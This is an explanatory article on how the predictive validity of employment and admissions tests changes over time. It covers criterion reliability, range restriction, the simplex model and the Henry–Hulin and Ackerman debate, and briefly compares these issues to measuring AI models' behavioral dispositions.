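# Dynamic criteria and the decay of predictive validity over time

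## What predictive validity is and what can change over time

Employers, armies and universities use tests to choose people before seeing how they perform. Predictive validity is how well test scores predict an outcome measured later, which psychologists call the criterion. The criterion might be sales, a supervisor's rating or time without an accident for a job test, and is usually grades for an admissions test. Criteria are dynamic when their averages, their ranking of people or their correlations with tests change over time. Personnel psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how dynamic criteria are. A test may predict a new employee's performance well in the first year and badly in the fifth, a pattern known as validity decay. An employer who checked the test only against first-year results could not detect this decline.

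The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Researchers test a model's disposition (how it tends to behave, as distinct from what it can do), for instance by counting how often it cooperates in a game with another player. Anyone relying on such a score needs to know how long it will predict the model's behavior, because developers replace their models and operators keep giving them new tasks, instructions and agents to deal with.

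### The validity coefficient and what lowers it

An airline that hires people to sell tickets by telephone might give every applicant a verbal reasoning test, hire some of them, and a year later look up the revenue each agent brings in per shift. Revenue is the criterion, and the correlation between test scores and revenue is the validity coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, the scores don't help predict who sells more, unless the relationship is nonlinear, and at 1 the airline could calculate each agent's revenue exactly from their score.

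Real coefficients are far below 1. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), which reviews a US military project on measuring job performance, uses an invented group of 400 people to illustrate a middling correlation of .40 between test and performance. In that group, 47 of the 100 people with low scores are unacceptable at the job, compared with only 2 of the 100 with high scores. That is a big difference for an employer, but more than half of the low scorers would have been adequate or better. The project's real correlations were mostly weaker. Across 23 military occupations, the services' general entrance test correlated between .10 and .49 with hands-on tests of job tasks, with a median of .26.

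Part of the shortfall comes from error in the criterion. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that is not random error. An agent's revenue depends partly on luck, since some months bring better callers, and a supervisor's rating partly reflects the supervisor's quirks. Suppose the airline's test correlates .40 with how well agents really perform, and the criterion has a reliability of .60, the figure Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report using for measures of overall job performance. The airline will then observe a correlation of .40 × √.60, or .31. Researchers recover the .40 by dividing the observed correlation by √.60, which is called the correction for attenuation. They usually don't correct for error in the test, because the airline has to hire on the scores it has, error included. The National Research Council also points out that this error matters little in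 a good test, since correcting for a test reliability of .90 raises a coefficient of .40 only to .42.

The airline also never learns how the people it turned away would have sold. The scores of the agents it hired bunch toward the top, and scores correlate less strongly with sales within a narrower group, an effect called range restriction. If the correlation among all applicants would be R, and the standard deviation of scores among the hired is a fraction u of what it was among applicants, then hiring on the test alone leaves an expected correlation of uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²). The formula applies when the relation is a straight line with the same scatter at every score. With R at .40 and u at .60, the expected correlation is .25. In the 23 military occupations, correcting for range restriction raised the median from .26 to .38. Quitting has a similar effect for as long as people keep leaving,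 so a fifth-year coefficient describes a different group from a first-year one.

An airline that doesn't want to wait a year can give the test to agents who already work there and compare their scores with their current revenue. Psychologists call this a concurrent study. A predictive study is slower, because the employer tests people before hiring them and measures the criterion afterwards. An early handbook, *Employment Psychology*, accepts either method but prefers testing new hires, because the employer then measures people as they are when they apply, before the firm's training has changed them. Researchers still seem to have favored the more convenient method, since about 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues examined are concurrent.

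Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) pooled validation studies published in two leading journals between 1964 and 1982 and found roughly equal coefficients for concurrent and predictive designs. Coefficients were lower where the employer had used the test to select people, as expected from range restriction. The similarity between designs is mildly reassuring about using the concurrent design as a shortcut, but it doesn't reveal much about validity in the fifth year, because the average for predictive studies mixes whatever intervals the researchers chose. The two designs also differ in other ways that could offset each other, such as how hard people try on the test and how much they gain by faking.

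Corrections can themselves distort validity estimates. Sackett and colleagues argue that for decades researchers took large range-restriction corrections from predictive studies and applied them to concurrent ones, where restriction is usually slight. Their revised estimate for cognitive ability tests is .31, down from the accepted .51. Anyone comparing an early coefficient with a late one should therefore check how each was corrected.

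Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, complained that research on how far validity generalizes had covered people, tests, tasks and workplaces but had mostly skipped time. They were concerned partly because employers estimate the financial value of a testing program from its validity in training or early in a career, then project that value over many years of employment. The estimate is wrong if validity falls during those years.

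### From the criterion problem to dynamic criteria

Revenue per shift is an imperfect criterion for the airline. It leaves out courtesy, which may bring a caller back next year, and it partly reflects which shifts an agent works. The National Research Council calls the first fault criterion deficiency and the second criterion contamination. There is no higher standard for checking the criterion itself, and psychologists have long called this the criterion problem.

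Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, traces how psychologists came to recognize the criterion problem. Early in the twentieth century, employers were struggling with accidents and very high turnover, so it was obvious what to predict, and psychologists concentrated on the tests. By mid-century they had hundreds of validity studies, which made it clear that they had taken far more care over the tests than over the outcomes. Articles on the problem then began to multiply.

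In 1956, the American industrial psychologist Edwin Ghiselli argued that job performance can have more than one dimension in three senses. It may consist of several things at any one moment, such as selling and punctuality (static dimensionality). Different people may be good at the same job in different ways (individual dimensionality). And the same measure may reflect different things in different periods (dynamic dimensionality), in which case sales in the first month and sales in the fortieth are not really scores on one scale. The debate over dynamic criteria grew out of this third sense.

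*Three Sources of Criterion Variance* (Inn, Hulin and Tucker, 1972) reports one of the fuller early applications of the scheme. The researchers collected eleven measures on 184 airline reservations agents in each of five consecutive months, including revenue, calls answered, the accuracy of computer entries, lateness and a supervisor's rating. They found more than one dimension in each of Ghiselli's senses. Five months is a short part of a career, and the researchers had to fill in some missing months statistically. They did not claim that their particular findings would hold elsewhere, but their warning about adding measures together applies more widely. Suppose an agent begins with a 5 for quality and a 1 for quantity, and later has a 1 for quality and a 5 for quantity. The total is 6 both times, so the composite criterion does not show that the agent now does the job in a completely different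 way.

People went on using "dynamic criteria" loosely, however. In 1985, Gerald Barrett, Marilyn Caldwell and Ralph Alexander distinguished three meanings of the term in a skeptical reanalysis of the published evidence. It could mean that a group's average performance changes over time, that the validity coefficient changes, or that workers change places in the ranking. The table illustrates these differences with five imaginary agents. It gives their test scores, the tickets they sell per shift in year 1, and three possible outcomes for year 3.

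| Agent | Test score | Year 1 | Year 3, version A | Year 3, version B | Year 3, version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 20 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| Ben | 60 | 26 | 36 | 40 | 32 |
| Carla | 70 | 22 | 32 | 30 | 40 |
| Dev | 80 | 30 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Emma | 90 | 27 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Average sales | | 25 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Correlation with test score | | .71 | .71 | .24 | .71 |
| Correlation with year 1 sales | | | 1.00 | .69 | .25 |

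In version A, everyone sells ten more tickets. The average rises by 40%, but the ranking stays the same and the test predicts exactly as well as before. Someone who plotted only the averages would see a strongly dynamic criterion, even though the airline would have no reason to change its hiring. Version B has the same average, but the ranking changes and validity falls to .24.

In version C, the agents' rank order changes more than in version B, and year 3 sales correlate only .25 with year 1 sales, yet the validity coefficient stays at .71. A change in workers' rank order therefore does not by itself mean that a test has stopped working. The test predicts only part of performance, and the rest can change without affecting that part.

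Real data can resemble version A. The National Research Council reports average hands-on performance for 7,093 service members, grouped into four bands by entrance-test score and four by time in service. Average performance rises with experience in every test-score band, and the bands keep their order. Even after more than three years, the lowest band performs slightly worse than the highest band does in its first year. These averages don't prove that the test's validity lasts, because the people with three years of service are different people from those with one, and some of the original intake will have left. Band averages can also keep their order while many individuals change rank within and across the bands.

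In *Dynamic Criteria and the Measurement of Change*, Hofmann, Jacobs and Baratta wanted researchers to track each person's performance over time and ask how these paths differ. In a sample of insurance salespeople, they found systematic trends in individual performance. If two agents improve steadily but at different rates, one may overtake the other, changing their ranking even though neither performed erratically.

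### The four parts of a validity coefficient

For someone who relies on a test, the change that matters most is a change in validity, and a coefficient can fall for quite different reasons. A simple equation keeps the reasons apart:

validity at time t = a × s(t) × w(t) × √q(t)

For the airline's test of verbal reasoning, the symbols stand for the following.

- a is how well the test captured the attribute on the day: the correlation between an applicant's score and the applicant's actual verbal reasoning at that time.
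- s(t) is the correlation between verbal reasoning on the day of the test and verbal reasoning at time t. It falls if some agents sharpen and others go rusty.
- w(t) is the weight of verbal reasoning in true performance at time t, in the form of a correlation. It falls if the airline moves talkative customers to a website and leaves its agents with routine data entry.
- q(t) is the reliability of the criterion at time t. Its square root is the correlation between recorded performance and true performance.

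The parts multiply because they form a chain. The score reflects the attribute as it was then, the attribute then is related to the attribute now, the attribute now contributes to performance, and the records capture performance with some error. Peterson, Hanson and Wolfe (1996), in *The Estimation of Incremental Validity in an Employment Setting*, give the rule for three measurements in a row. If the outer two are uncorrelated when the middle one is held constant, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with the middle one. The equation extends that rule along the whole chain.

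It works only if the test has no other route to the outcome, which is a substantial assumption. A supervisor who has seen the test scores may rate high scorers generously. An agent with strong verbal reasoning may win the best accounts in the first month, and those accounts may keep producing revenue after the original advantage has gone. The test and the criterion may also share a format. The National Research Council compared two criteria in 13 military occupations, a written test of job knowledge and a hands-on test. Written aptitude tests predicted the written criterion better than the hands-on one in all 13. Some of that extra correlation may come from skill at written tests, which would be a second route. All four numbers must also describe the same group of people, so turnover can shift the product even if nobody who stays has changed.

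If a is .80, s is .90, w is .50 and q is .70, the airline observes a coefficient of .80 × .90 × .50 × √.70, or .30. Two years later it repeats the study and gets .23, but it cannot tell from the coefficient alone which part changed. The agents may have changed, lowering s to .70. Verbal reasoning may instead matter less to the work, lowering w to .39 even though the agents are the same. A drop in the reliability of the criterion, q, from .70 to .42 could also produce the .23.

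The airline would want to know which quantity has fallen, because each calls for a different remedy. If s has fallen, the agents' old scores are out of date, and testing them again would help. If w has fallen, new scores on the same test would predict no better than the old ones, and the airline needs a different test. If q has fallen, the test may be fine, and the airline needs to improve its record-keeping. A poor test has a low a, which lowers the coefficient at every date, but a is fixed on the day of the test and cannot make validity decline afterwards.

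In a concurrent study, the test and criterion are measured at the same time, so s in the equation is 1 by definition. Concurrent studies make up most of the research record, but psychologists can't use them to measure how much validity is lost because people change.

The other parts of the equation may change too. Sackett and colleagues compare their estimate of .31 for cognitive ability, which comes from data at least fifty years old, with a newer estimate of .23 from Griebie and colleagues, who pooled 113 studies from this century. Griebie and colleagues suggest that work now involves fewer factory jobs and more teamwork, so good performance is defined more broadly and reasoning counts for less. This would mean that w fell, and that a job's demands can change while its title stays the same. The hypothesis concerns different workers in two eras, so it is not evidence that validity decays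 between one person's first year and fifth.

Reliability also differs between jobs. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Sackett and colleagues, found that measures of overall performance have an average reliability of .61 for non-managers and .46 for managers. If the airline promoted its agents to management, a coefficient of .30 would fall to about .26 even if the test's relation to their true performance stayed the same.

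Psychologists have argued mostly over s and w. Hulin and colleagues suggested that either could explain falling validity, since people's abilities may change, or the task may come to draw on different abilities as people practise it. Even a simple retest can leave the cause unclear. Researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses reported that second scores on the US military's aptitude battery had higher validity than first scores. Peterson and colleagues considered two explanations. People's abilities may have changed between the tests, so that the second scores were closer to the abilities they brought to the job (a higher s), or the second test may have measured unchanged abilities with less error (a higher a). Their literature review found no preponderance of evidence for either, though they doubted that real change would explain much for this battery among Navy recruits. To separate the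 two, researchers need to measure the same people enough times to tell lasting change from error.

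## The simplex pattern in repeated measures of performance

When researchers measure the same people's performance many times, neighboring measurements usually correlate most strongly, and the correlations shrink steadily as the lag (the interval between two measurements) grows. Louis Guttman, a sociologist and statistician, described correlation tables with this pattern in 1954 and called them simplexes. He had in mind tests ordered from simple to complex. In 1960 the American psychologist Lloyd Humphreys examined simplexes formed by repeating one measure over time. Ackerman (1989), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities*, calls the pattern "fundamental and ubiquitous" in studies of practice.

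In a 1987 review, Rebecca Henry and Charles Hulin counted simplex tables as evidence that tests lose validity over time. Ackerman objected that a simplex contains only correlations between earlier and later performance, not between test scores and performance. Henry and Hulin therefore needed a further step to reach a conclusion about tests, and the algebra of the simplex shows what that step assumes.

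### The product rule

Suppose the airline records its agents' sales in five successive quarters, and each quarter's sales correlate .80 with the next quarter's. In a perfect simplex, the rule given earlier for three measurements in a row holds for any occasions i, j and k, taken in order:

r(i,k) = r(i,j) × r(j,k)

The first and third quarters therefore correlate at .80 × .80, or .64. Each additional quarter multiplies the correlation by .80, giving .51 for the first and fourth quarters and .41 for the first and fifth.

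| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1.00 | .80 | .64 | .51 | .41 |
| Q2 | | 1.00 | .80 | .64 | .51 |
| Q3 | | | 1.00 | .80 | .64 |
| Q4 | | | | 1.00 | .80 |
| Q5 | | | | | 1.00 |

Revelle (2016) extends this table to twelve occasions in *Psychology 454*, a set of lecture slides, and the decline continues toward zero, with the first occasion correlating only .09 with the last.

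A simple process that generates the table is

Y(t) = .8 × Y(t−1) + .6 × e(t)

Here Y(t) is an agent's sales in quarter t, in standard deviations above or below the average. The term e(t), in the same units, is what is new in that quarter and unrelated to all earlier sales. Each quarter, an agent keeps 80% of the previous quarter's lead or deficit and adds .6e(t). The .6 keeps the spread of sales constant, because .8² + .6² = 1.

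In this process, first-quarter sales are related to third-quarter sales only through second-quarter sales. Agents who sold the same amount in the second quarter have the same expected sales in the third, whether they had fallen to that level or climbed to it. Statisticians check for this with a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two measures after controlling for a third. The numerator of its formula is r(1,3) − r(1,2) × r(2,3). In a perfect simplex, r(1,3) equals the product of the other two correlations (here, both are .64), so the partial correlation is zero.

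Many processes have the simplex property. Groen (1971), in *Stochastic Processes and the Guttman Simplex*, shows that a learning process has it if the sequence of successes and errors is Markovian, meaning that the next outcome depends only on the present one. With some assumptions about reliability, and after correction for attenuation, the property also holds for all-or-none learning, in which a learner goes directly from not knowing an answer to knowing it completely. Correlations can therefore decline smoothly across a group even when each individual changes in a single jump.

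A simplex can arise even when the work rewards exactly the same qualities throughout, because the equation above has the same two coefficients in every quarter and e(t) could be just a fresh draw of good and bad accounts. Ackerman takes the pattern to imply that people continuously change rank, and the ranks do change. But his further inference, that the underlying determinants of performance must therefore change during practice too, calls for caution.

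### What measurement error does to the table

Sales records contain error, so a real table never fits the product rule perfectly. Joreskog (1970), in *Estimation and Testing of Simplex Models ANCOVA*, distinguishes the perfect simplex from the quasi-simplex, in which true performance follows the rule and each recorded measurement adds error.

Suppose the records have a reliability of .90 in every quarter. An observed correlation is then the true one times √.90 × √.90, which is simply .90. The .80 between neighboring quarters becomes .72, and the .64 at two quarters' lag becomes .58. The partial correlation between the first and third quarters is now

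(.576 − .72²) / (1 − .72²) = .12

This .12 arises because the second-quarter record is an imperfect measure of how well the agent was selling, and the first-quarter record helps a little in correcting it. In this example, first-quarter performance has no lasting influence that bypasses the second quarter, though a researcher might take the .12 as a sign of one. With the more typical reliability of .60, the observed correlations would be .48 and .38 and the partial correlation would be .20.

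Constant error of this kind lowers every correlation by the same proportion, so it cannot make them decline with lag. Declining reliability, however, can produce a pattern that resembles a simplex. Even if the agents' true ranking never changes, worsening record-keeping at the airline could lower reliability from .90 to .70, .50 and .40 over the four quarters. First-quarter sales would then correlate .79, .67 and .60 with sales in the later quarters, much as in a simplex. The rest of the table shows the difference. The third and fourth quarters would correlate only .45, although they are adjacent, whereas in the simplex above they correlate as strongly as the first two.

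Revelle warns students that reliability and carryover from one occasion to the next are confounded. A single correlation of .72 could come from a carryover of .80 and a reliability of .90, or from a carryover of .90 and a reliability of .80. Longer lags help to separate them, because the correlation across two quarters would be .58 in the first case and .65 in the second. In a quasi-simplex, one can calculate the reliability of a middle measurement by multiplying its correlations with the measurements before and after it, then dividing by the correlation between those two (.72 × .72 / .576 = .90 in the first case). The calculation needs a neighbor on each side, so it doesn't work for the first or last occasion, which are often the two that an employer most wants to compare.

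### Whether a simplex forces a test to lose validity

Now add the airline's verbal reasoning test, taken before hiring. Write v(t) for its validity coefficient in quarter t, and c for its correlation with e(t), the new part of performance in each quarter. From the equation for Y(t), it follows that

v(t) = .8 × v(t−1) + .6 × c

If the test relates only to starting performance, c is zero and validity falls by a fifth every quarter. A coefficient of .50 drops to .40, .32 and .26. Henry and Hulin's argument depends on this case. But the test might also correlate .10 with whatever is new in performance each quarter, perhaps because the airline keeps changing its fares and agents with strong verbal reasoning learn the changes faster. A validity of .30 would then lose .06 each quarter and gain .06 back, so it would stay at .30.

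| Test's relation to performance | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at .50, c = 0 | .50 | .40 | .32 | .26 | 0 |
| Starts at .50, c = .10 | .50 | .46 | .43 | .40 | .30 |
| Starts at .30, c = .10 | .30 | .30 | .30 | .30 | .30 |
| Starts at .10, c = .10 | .10 | .14 | .17 | .20 | .30 |

The correlations among the five quarters' sales are identical in all four rows. The same simplex appears whether validity falls to zero, falls partway, holds steady or rises, so an employer can't use it to determine which is happening.

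This cannot go on indefinitely, because a test's squared correlations with mutually uncorrelated variables cannot add up to more than 1. For the test that holds steady at .30, the sum reaches 1 after 91 more quarters (.30² + 91 × .10² = 1), or almost 23 years. If a perfect simplex continued forever with the same carryover, every fixed test would eventually lose its validity, as Henry and Hulin inferred, but their inference doesn't follow over the few months or years that most studies last.

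In the steady case, if verbal reasoning helps agents adapt every quarter, the changes in different quarters share a cause and will correlate slightly, at about .01. The table then departs a little from a simplex, with a correlation of about .45 instead of .41 between the first and fifth quarters. This difference would be hard to detect in a sample of 184 people, the number of reservations agents in the study by Inn and colleagues, because a correlation of .41 has a standard error of about .06 in a sample that size.

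Even where validity falls, the loss to the employer depends on how the spread of performance changes. In the equation above, the spread is constant and early leads fade. Joreskog also bases simplex models on the Wiener process, in which independent changes accumulate and early leads last. Suppose agents' first-quarter sales have a standard deviation of 4 tickets per shift, and each later quarter adds an unrelated change with a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation of sales then grows from 4 to 5, 5.8 and 6.6. These sales also form a perfect simplex, and the validity of a test that relates only to starting performance falls from .50 to .40, .34 and .30.

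An agent who scored one standard deviation above average on the test is expected to sell 2 more tickets than the average agent in the first quarter (.50 × 4) and still about 2 more in the fourth (.30 × 6.6). The correlation fell only because other differences between agents grew. If the spread of sales had stayed at 4 tickets, the same agent's expected lead would have shrunk to about 1 ticket. An airline that estimates the value of its testing program should therefore look at the spread of sales as well as the correlation.

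Ackerman reviewed 24 short laboratory experiments on skill learning and found that differences between people in response time shrank by an average of 34% with practice. If validity fell from .50 to .26 at the same time, the high scorers would keep only about a third of their original lead. But on tasks where people can't learn one fixed response to each stimulus, the differences held steady or grew.

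### Ackerman's objection to Henry and Hulin

In his 1989 comment, Ackerman accused Henry and Hulin of "untenable assumptions that equate ability with job sample measures". A job sample is a test in which applicants do a piece of the job itself. He objected that, in tables of performance on successive trials, they had treated performance on the first trial as if it were an ability test. He also thought their claim of a universal decline in validity conflicted with existing data.

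Hulin and colleagues repeated the procedure a year later and defended it. They read the first row of each table as a sequence of validity coefficients, with first-trial performance predicting performance on the second trial, the third and so on. They accepted that first-trial performance isn't identical to the usual ability test, but called the distinction between it and a job sample given before hiring "more apparent than real". They also reported the performance tables separately from studies that used real ability tests, so readers can accept one set of evidence without the other.

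Their reply is convincing for job samples. If the airline gave applicants an hour on the phones and scored the sales, it would be measuring something very close to first-quarter performance. In a simplex, first-quarter performance is unrelated to later changes, so c is zero or nearly zero for this test, and its validity should decline along with the first row.

The reply doesn't work for a test of verbal reasoning, because nothing in the table determines c. Hulin and colleagues define ability as a person's current stock of relevant skills and knowledge, not as a fixed capacity, which makes it reasonable to treat first-trial performance as a measure of ability. But the definition doesn't show that another measure taken on the same day is unrelated to what people will learn next year.

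They make a better argument by applying the simplex to abilities instead of performance. They write that if gains in an ability are independent of its earlier level, people's abilities after extensive practice should be nearly independent of the abilities for which an employer chose them. They cite work by Humphreys and others in which repeated measures of ability fit a simplex very well. This argument bears directly on s, the stability of the attribute itself.

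How much validity decays depends on how fast abilities change, and a simplex pattern can arise whether they change slowly or quickly. If agents' verbal reasoning correlated .98 from one year to the next, it would still correlate .90 over five years, which would lower a validity of .30 only to .27. If the yearly correlation were .80, the five-year correlation would be .33, and the validity would fall to about .10. Peterson and colleagues note that intelligence scores are less stable in children, who are improving quickly, than in adolescents and adults, so correlations from childhood probably exaggerate how fast an adult employee's abilities change.

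Studies of more than 20 law schools help test the disagreement. Hulin and colleagues describe them as the one striking exception to their findings. The validity of the admission test fell over the three years of study, while the validity of undergraduate grades held steady or rose slightly. Both predictors were compared with the same criterion, law school grades, so the year-to-year correlations among those grades were the same for both. The equation for v(t) allows the two validities to diverge in this way if undergraduate grades have a higher c. They might have one because they partly reflect study habits that students use in every new course, though Hulin and colleagues saw no obvious explanation.

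Ackerman also argues that changes in a task's mental demands affect the correlations between abilities and performance more than the correlations between trials, which gives him a further reason to keep the two apart. He accepts evidence that some perceptual and motor abilities correlate weakly with performance at first and more strongly with practice, even though the correlations between trials form a simplex. Steele-Johnson, Osburn and Pieper (2000), in *A Review and Extension of Current Models of Dynamic Criteria*, likewise treat the stability of performance as separate from the stability of its relationship with ability.

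Ackerman was therefore right about the inference. Hulin and colleagues may still be right about validity decay, since most of the sequences they collected with separate predictors also declined (44 of 54, compared with all 23 of the performance tables). But for ordinary employment tests, the argument has to rest on those 54 sequences, and the performance tables can add little to it.

### Other processes that leave a similar table

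The examples so far assume that the simplex correctly describes how performance changes, but other processes can produce tables that look much the same over a handful of measurements.

Performance may have a stable part and a part that drifts. Suppose 30% of the variance in sales comes from differences between agents that never change, and the rest follows a simplex with a carryover of .71. Neighboring quarters still correlate .80, but as quarters get further apart, the correlation falls toward .30, the stable share of the variance, instead of zero. A test that correlates .50 with the stable part and zero with the drifting part has a validity of .50 × √.30, or .27, in every quarter.

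Alternatively, each agent may have a personal growth curve. In a hypothetical example with five yearly measurements, each agent's true sales follow a straight line, with a slope that differs between agents. True sales in year 3 have a variance of 1, and yearly gains have a variance of .10 and are unrelated to the year-3 level. Each record also includes random error with a variance of .30. The table compares the resulting correlations with those from the other processes.

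| Process | 1 period later | 2 periods | 3 periods | 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simplex | .80 | .64 | .51 | .41 |
| Quasi-simplex, reliability .90 | .72 | .58 | .46 | .37 |
| Stable part plus drift | .80 | .66 | .56 | .48 |
| Straight-line growth plus error | .78 | .67 | .52 | .35 |

*Correlation of the first measurement with each later one.*

The rows differ slightly in how their entries decline. In both simplexes, each entry is .80 times the one before it. With a stable part, the decline slows (the ratios are .82, .85 and .87), and with straight-line growth it speeds up (.86, .77 and .68). But these values have no sampling error, and with 184 agents the gap between .41 and .48 is only a little more than one standard error. A longer study would make the first and third rows easy to tell apart, since at a lag of eleven periods the perfect simplex gives .09 and the stable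 part plus drift gives .32.

Rogosa and Willett (1985), in *Satisfying a Simplex Structure is Simpler than it should be*, made this criticism using an example of five repeated measurements with a known structure very different from a simplex. A simplex model still fitted the example excellently by the usual statistical test. They concluded that markedly different kinds of growth can produce indistinguishable tables, so a good fit can be misleading.

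The test can sometimes distinguish a simplex from growth curves. Mandys, Dolan and Molenaar (1994), in *Two Aspects of the Simplex Model*, found various circumstances in which it rejects a simplex for growth-curve data. When they instead fitted growth curves to data from a simplex, the wrong model again sometimes passed. In Revelle's slides, the test firmly rejected a straight-line growth model for simulated simplex data in which average scores rose in equal steps over four occasions. The simulation had 1,000 people, a sample size that few studies of job performance reach.

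Growth curves don't always produce correlations that decline as the time between measurements increases. Peterson and colleagues point to the case where those who start ahead also gain the most. Everyone may improve a great deal, but the ranking barely changes, so early and late scores remain highly correlated. This pattern is not a simplex, because the gains depend on the starting score.

The trends that Hofmann and colleagues found among insurance salespeople make growth curves a plausible model of performance in real sales jobs. They don't rule out drift, since a salesperson can improve steadily over the years and still have unrelated ups and downs from quarter to quarter. In *Genetic simplex model in the classical twin design*, Dolan and Franic (2016) recommend simplex-family models for questions about stability and growth curves for questions about trajectories, and note that researchers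 can combine them.

Which description is right matters to an employer choosing a test. In the straight-line example, a perfect measure of agents' year-3 level would correlate between .77 and .88 with recorded sales in each of the five years. A perfect measure of how fast they improve would correlate −.49 with sales in the first year, because the fast improvers start low, and +.49 in the fifth. An airline that validated this second test against first-year sales would reject a good predictor of later performance. In a perfect simplex of the kind described earlier, such a test could not exist, because each quarter's change is unrelated to the last, so agents have no lasting rate of improvement to measure.

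## How far validity falls, and how much is statistical artifact

In 1985, Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander reanalyzed the research on all three meanings of dynamic criteria. Peterson and colleagues report that Barrett's team judged the evidence weak for changes in both validity and workers' rank order. The team attributed the changes that earlier researchers had found to methodological artifacts such as "temporal unreliability and restriction of range".

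A change in the validity coefficient is an artifact if it comes from how an employer records performance, or from which workers remain to be measured, while the test's relation to true performance stays the same. Unreliable records and a narrow range both lower correlations, but they produce a decline only if the records become less reliable or the range narrows over time. Hulin and colleagues describe one way the range could narrow. If a task has a maximum score and practice brings most people close to it, late scores bunch together and late validities look low. Conversely, when nearly everyone scores close to zero at first, the early validities come out too low, which hides a decline.

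### The 1989 reply

James Austin, Lloyd Humphreys and Charles Hulin replied to the reanalysis in 1989. According to Peterson and colleagues, they raised three objections: its statistical tests had low power, meaning they were likely to miss a real change; it compared correlations two at a time instead of considering the whole table; and it relabeled the changes "temporal unreliability" instead of explaining them.

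A simple example illustrates the complaint about power. Suppose a test's validity really falls from .40 to .30, and a researcher compares the two coefficients at the usual 5% significance level. With a separate sample of 100 workers for each coefficient, the researcher has about a 12% chance of detecting the fall. Measuring the same 100 workers twice raises that chance somewhat, because the two coefficients share much of their sampling error, and the shared error cancels out in the comparison. How much cancels depends on how strongly the two performance measures correlate.

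| Design | Chance of detecting the fall with samples of 100 | Workers needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 12% | about 1,200 in each |
| Same workers, performance correlates .60 | 22% | about 540 |
| Same workers, performance correlates .80 | 39% | about 270 |

A reviewer who counts significant results can therefore miss a decline that occurs in every study. Suppose 20 studies each compare two separate samples of 100, one from each date, and true validity falls from .40 to .30 in all of them. Two or three would show a significant difference, and the reviewer might conclude that validity is usually stable. But about 16 of the 20 would show a lower coefficient at the later date. If validity never changed, the probability of 16 or more doing so would be only about .006.

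Comparing coefficients in pairs similarly wastes information. If validity is .40, .36, .33 and .30 in four successive years, no year's coefficient differs significantly from the next year's in samples of ordinary size. Yet if validity were constant and each coefficient came from a separate sample of the same size, the chance of the coefficients falling every year would be only 1 in 24.

The objection to "temporal unreliability" is partly about wording, but it also affects estimates of validity. Take the simplex from the airline example, with a test that relates only to starting performance. Validity falls from .50 to .40, .32 and .26, while first-quarter sales correlate .80, .64 and .51 with sales in the later quarters. Someone who treats everything that fails to carry over from the first quarter as error could divide each later validity by the matching correlation and get .50 every time.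 This correction removes the decline, even though the agents' rank order really has changed and the test has lost about half of its predictive power. A correction for unreliability should remove only random error in the records, so researchers need an estimate of that error that excludes lasting changes in performance.

Finding few significant differences in small samples is therefore poor evidence that validity is stable, but this does not prove that validity falls. Researchers had to pool the trends from many studies to learn more.

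### The 1990 meta-analysis

Hulin and colleagues did this with 77 sequences of correlations from 41 articles. In 54 sequences, a test or other predictor forecast performance on several later occasions. The other 23 used performance in the first trial or period to forecast later performance, as in the simplex tables. The researchers included only studies that followed the same people and reported at least three correlations. They fitted a straight line to each sequence and took the difference between the line's two ends as the change in validity. They preferred this to subtracting the last coefficient from the first because any single coefficient can be high or low by chance.

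Validity declined in 44 of the 54 prediction sequences and in all 23 performance sequences. Without corrections, the average fall in the prediction sequences was .15.

The average correlation between validity and the order of the measurements was −.80 in the prediction sequences and −.94 in the performance sequences. These figures measure how regular the declines were, not how steep. A validity that fell from .40 to .39 to .38 would have a correlation of −1.00 with order, even though the drop would be too small to matter to an employer.

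Small declines in validity could also produce the share of declining sequences that Hulin and colleagues found. In the imaginary set of 20 studies, a true fall of only .10 produced a lower coefficient in about four studies out of five, which is close to their proportion. The 54 sequences are also not all independent. A study that reported several predictors contributed a sequence for each one, based on the same workers and the same later performance. A change in that study's criterion could therefore have lowered the coefficients in several sequences together.

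The average fall of .15 has no unit of time, so it is hard for an employer to apply. The prediction studies lasted from 8 minutes to almost 22 years, had between 3 and 22 measurements, and included tasks such as keeping a stylus on a rotating target and flying an aircraft. Validity fell more in sequences with more measurements, so duration or practice probably matters, but dividing .15 by an average number of years would mix practice trials a minute apart with stages of a career.

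Publication bias seems a smaller worry. Hulin and colleagues point out that few of these studies were mainly about trends over time, so authors and editors had little reason to favor falling validities over stable ones.

### What the corrections did

The researchers tested whether the declines remained after correction for the statistical artifacts named in 1985. They based the correction for range restriction on changes in the standard deviation of performance. They calculated each study's average standard deviation and adjusted each coefficient to the value expected if performance had that spread on every occasion. Only 35% of the studies reported standard deviations or variances. For unreliability, they used the standard correction for attenuation.

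| Correction | Sequences they could correct | Sequences with a steeper decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Range restriction | 15 | 7 |
| Unreliability | 31 | 25 |
| Both | 14 | 12 |

Hulin and colleagues concluded that the artifacts had hidden some of the decline, the opposite of what the 1985 reanalysis proposed. The counts only partly support this conclusion. Correcting for range restriction made the decline steeper about half the time, as expected if changes in spread had no consistent direction. That is still a reasonable answer to the claim that narrowing ranges explain the decline. But most of the steepening came from the correction for unreliability, which is the weaker of the two corrections.

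The studies did not report the criterion's reliability 90% of the time. The researchers substituted the correlation between adjacent trials where they had one, and made no correction where they did not. In a simplex, that correlation is the carryover multiplied by the reliability, so using it as the reliability counts real change as error. This makes the reliability estimate too low, and dividing by its square root raises validity too much.

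If the excess were the same on every occasion, it would make the decline look only slightly larger. The problem arises when performance becomes steadier with practice. Suppose a test correlates .30 with recorded performance both early and late, and the records have a reliability of .80 throughout, so validity has not changed. Early on, people's rankings change quickly and the carryover is .70. Later, the rankings settle and the carryover rises to .95.

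| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Observed validity | .30 | .30 |
| True reliability | .80 | .80 |
| Correlation between adjacent trials | .56 | .76 |
| Validity corrected with the true reliability | .34 | .34 |
| Validity corrected with the adjacent correlation | .40 | .34 |

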